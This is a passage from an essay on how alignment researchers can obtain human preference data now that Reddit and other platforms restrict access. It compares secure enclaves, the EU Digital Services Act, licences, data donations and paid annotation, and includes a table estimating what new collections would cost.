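*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites earlier researchers who call the loss of platform data a "data abyss" in which even basic replication is no longer possible. That description is too bleak for research on preference data, since most of the important datasets survive, but it is fair for teams whose work depends on new Reddit posts.

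Researchers also lose access to the models they test when companies retire them. Klem and Peters therefore released all 57,000 answers they collected, along with the program that gathered them. Other researchers can rescore the answers even if the models are gone.

### Secure access that keeps the data in place

Burnat and Davidson recommend secure enclaves. Like OpenMined's software, these let researchers analyse a platform's data without taking it away. They argue that the obstacles to such access are institutional rather than technical.

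Researchers working in an enclave could not release an open dataset. They could train a reward model there, but the platform might refuse to release it in case the model had memorised some of the text.

The data in an enclave can also be incomplete. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used dummy accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended during two election periods. They looked for the same posts in the companies' official research tools, which run in controlled environments. Up to about half of the posts and up to about 83% of the accompanying information were missing. Meta's tool also gave posts new identifiers, so the researchers couldn't use the original identifiers to look up posts they had already seen. If an enclave for forum votes had similar gaps, for instance if it left out the comments that had lost, it could badly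 skew a reward model trained on its data.

Reddit could keep a set of recent votes private, let researchers submit reward models, and return only each model's accuracy. No posts would leave the company, and the submitted models could not have memorised votes cast after their training. Researchers would gain an up-to-date test but no training data, and Reddit would still decide who could take part.

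### Does the Digital Services Act help?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. These are services the European Commission has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. One part of the article covers public data, and another lets vetted researchers apply for private data through a national regulator.

Neither part covered the main forums when Burnat and Davidson finished their audit in December 2024. The designated services included X, YouTube, TikTok and Wikipedia, but not Reddit, Stack Exchange or Quora. If the Commission designated Reddit, the provision on private data might let approved researchers study individual voting records, which no open dataset contains.

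Most alignment research would still struggle to qualify. Researchers can apply from anywhere, but they must work for a non-profit institution and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to fundamental rights, elections and public security. A study of whether a platform's own chatbot misleads voters has a good claim, but a project to train a better reward model doesn't, even if the model would eventually make chatbots safer. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms have rejected proposals because they didn't deal exclusively with these risks.

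Even researchers who qualify may not get access. For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19. Most of those who had applied for data under the Act had been turned down or were still waiting. Enforcement has since become firmer. The Commission has fined X €120 million in a decision that covered X's poor data access for researchers, and has reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. But firmer enforcement will not give researchers access to Reddit votes unless the Commission first designates Reddit.

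### Licences and donations

A licence for public-interest use would address the problem more directly. Reddit could let a group of universities train on, keep and publish a fixed set of threads if they regularly removed comments that users had deleted. There seems to be no public example of such a licence for preference data.

Reddit has a financial reason to refuse, because companies that now pay for its posts could download the free copy instead. It might accept a ban on commercial use or a delay of a year or two before publication. Even then, researchers would depend on its goodwill. Mimizuka and colleagues describe research that needs the agreement of the company being studied as "independence by permission", a phrase borrowed from an analysis of Meta's work with academics. A team that wanted to show that Reddit's votes were biased might find its licence hard to renew.

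Chatbot users can also donate their conversations to researchers, as WildChat's users did. But a chat usually contains only one answer to each prompt, so it becomes preference data only when somebody compares that answer with another. Donors can leave out embarrassing conversations, and the people they mention haven't agreed to have their information shared.

Donation might work even better for forum votes. European law gives people the right to access personal data that companies hold about them, so Reddit users could request their voting records and give them to researchers with answers to a few background questions. Votes from a few thousand volunteers would not replace SHP, and the volunteers would not be typical voters. But their records could show how experts and beginners, or men and women, voted on the same comments, which scraped data has never been able to do.

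### What a new open collection would cost

Researchers can also pay people to make new comparisons, with clear consent to publication. Annotators for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At an assumed three minutes each, its 233,319 comparisons would have taken about 11,666 hours and cost between $0.33 million and $1.05 million in pay.

The same assumptions give these estimates for other collections:

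| Collection | Judgments | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many comparisons as HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 350 | $9,800 to $31,500 |
| Ten verdicts on each of ELEPHANT's 4,000 Reddit posts | 40,000 | 2,000 | $56,000 to $180,000 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 11,666 | $0.33 million to $1.05 million |
| As many comparisons as SHP | 385,563 | 19,278 | $0.54 million to $1.74 million |

Every figure in the last two columns would double if each judgment took six minutes. The estimates also leave out the cost of recruitment, software, translation and checking, all of which Community Alignment needed. Each judgment would cost $1.40 to $4.50, at least twice Skywork's figure for a human label. A team could pay less for simpler work or in fewer countries.

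A university group could afford the first collection in the table and perhaps the second. The larger ones need funding from a foundation, a government or a company. Once somebody has paid for a collection, every other team can use the data for free. But the data will age as SHP has, so the funder would have to pay for a new collection every few years.

### Are scraped votes worth replacing?

There is a strong argument that researchers should spend this money and stop worrying about Reddit. Documented data shows who made each judgment, what instructions they had and whether others agreed. Participants consented, so a university can publish the data without wondering whose comments it contains. Where several people judged the same answers, as in part of Community Alignment, researchers can separate real disagreement from careless clicking, which they can't do with ten million anonymous votes.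 A few thousand documented comparisons are more useful than all of SHP for studying how values differ between people.

The argument is weaker when the subject is a community's own standards. A paid annotator can say which history answer they like, but can only guess what the regulars of AskHistorians would accept. Spangher and colleagues also argue that people who know they are being studied tend to express the preferences they can explain. Forum users vote because they care about the answer or because it made them laugh, and no one asks them to justify their votes.

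Researchers can also check the two kinds of data against each other. They could take 1,000 pairs from SHP, hide the scores and ask ten people to judge each pair independently. On the assumptions above, that would cost $14,000 to $45,000 in pay. If the annotators came from the same subreddits as the voters, the results would help show how far Reddit's scores reflect what users prefer rather than users following one another, a question the Stanford team left open in 2023.
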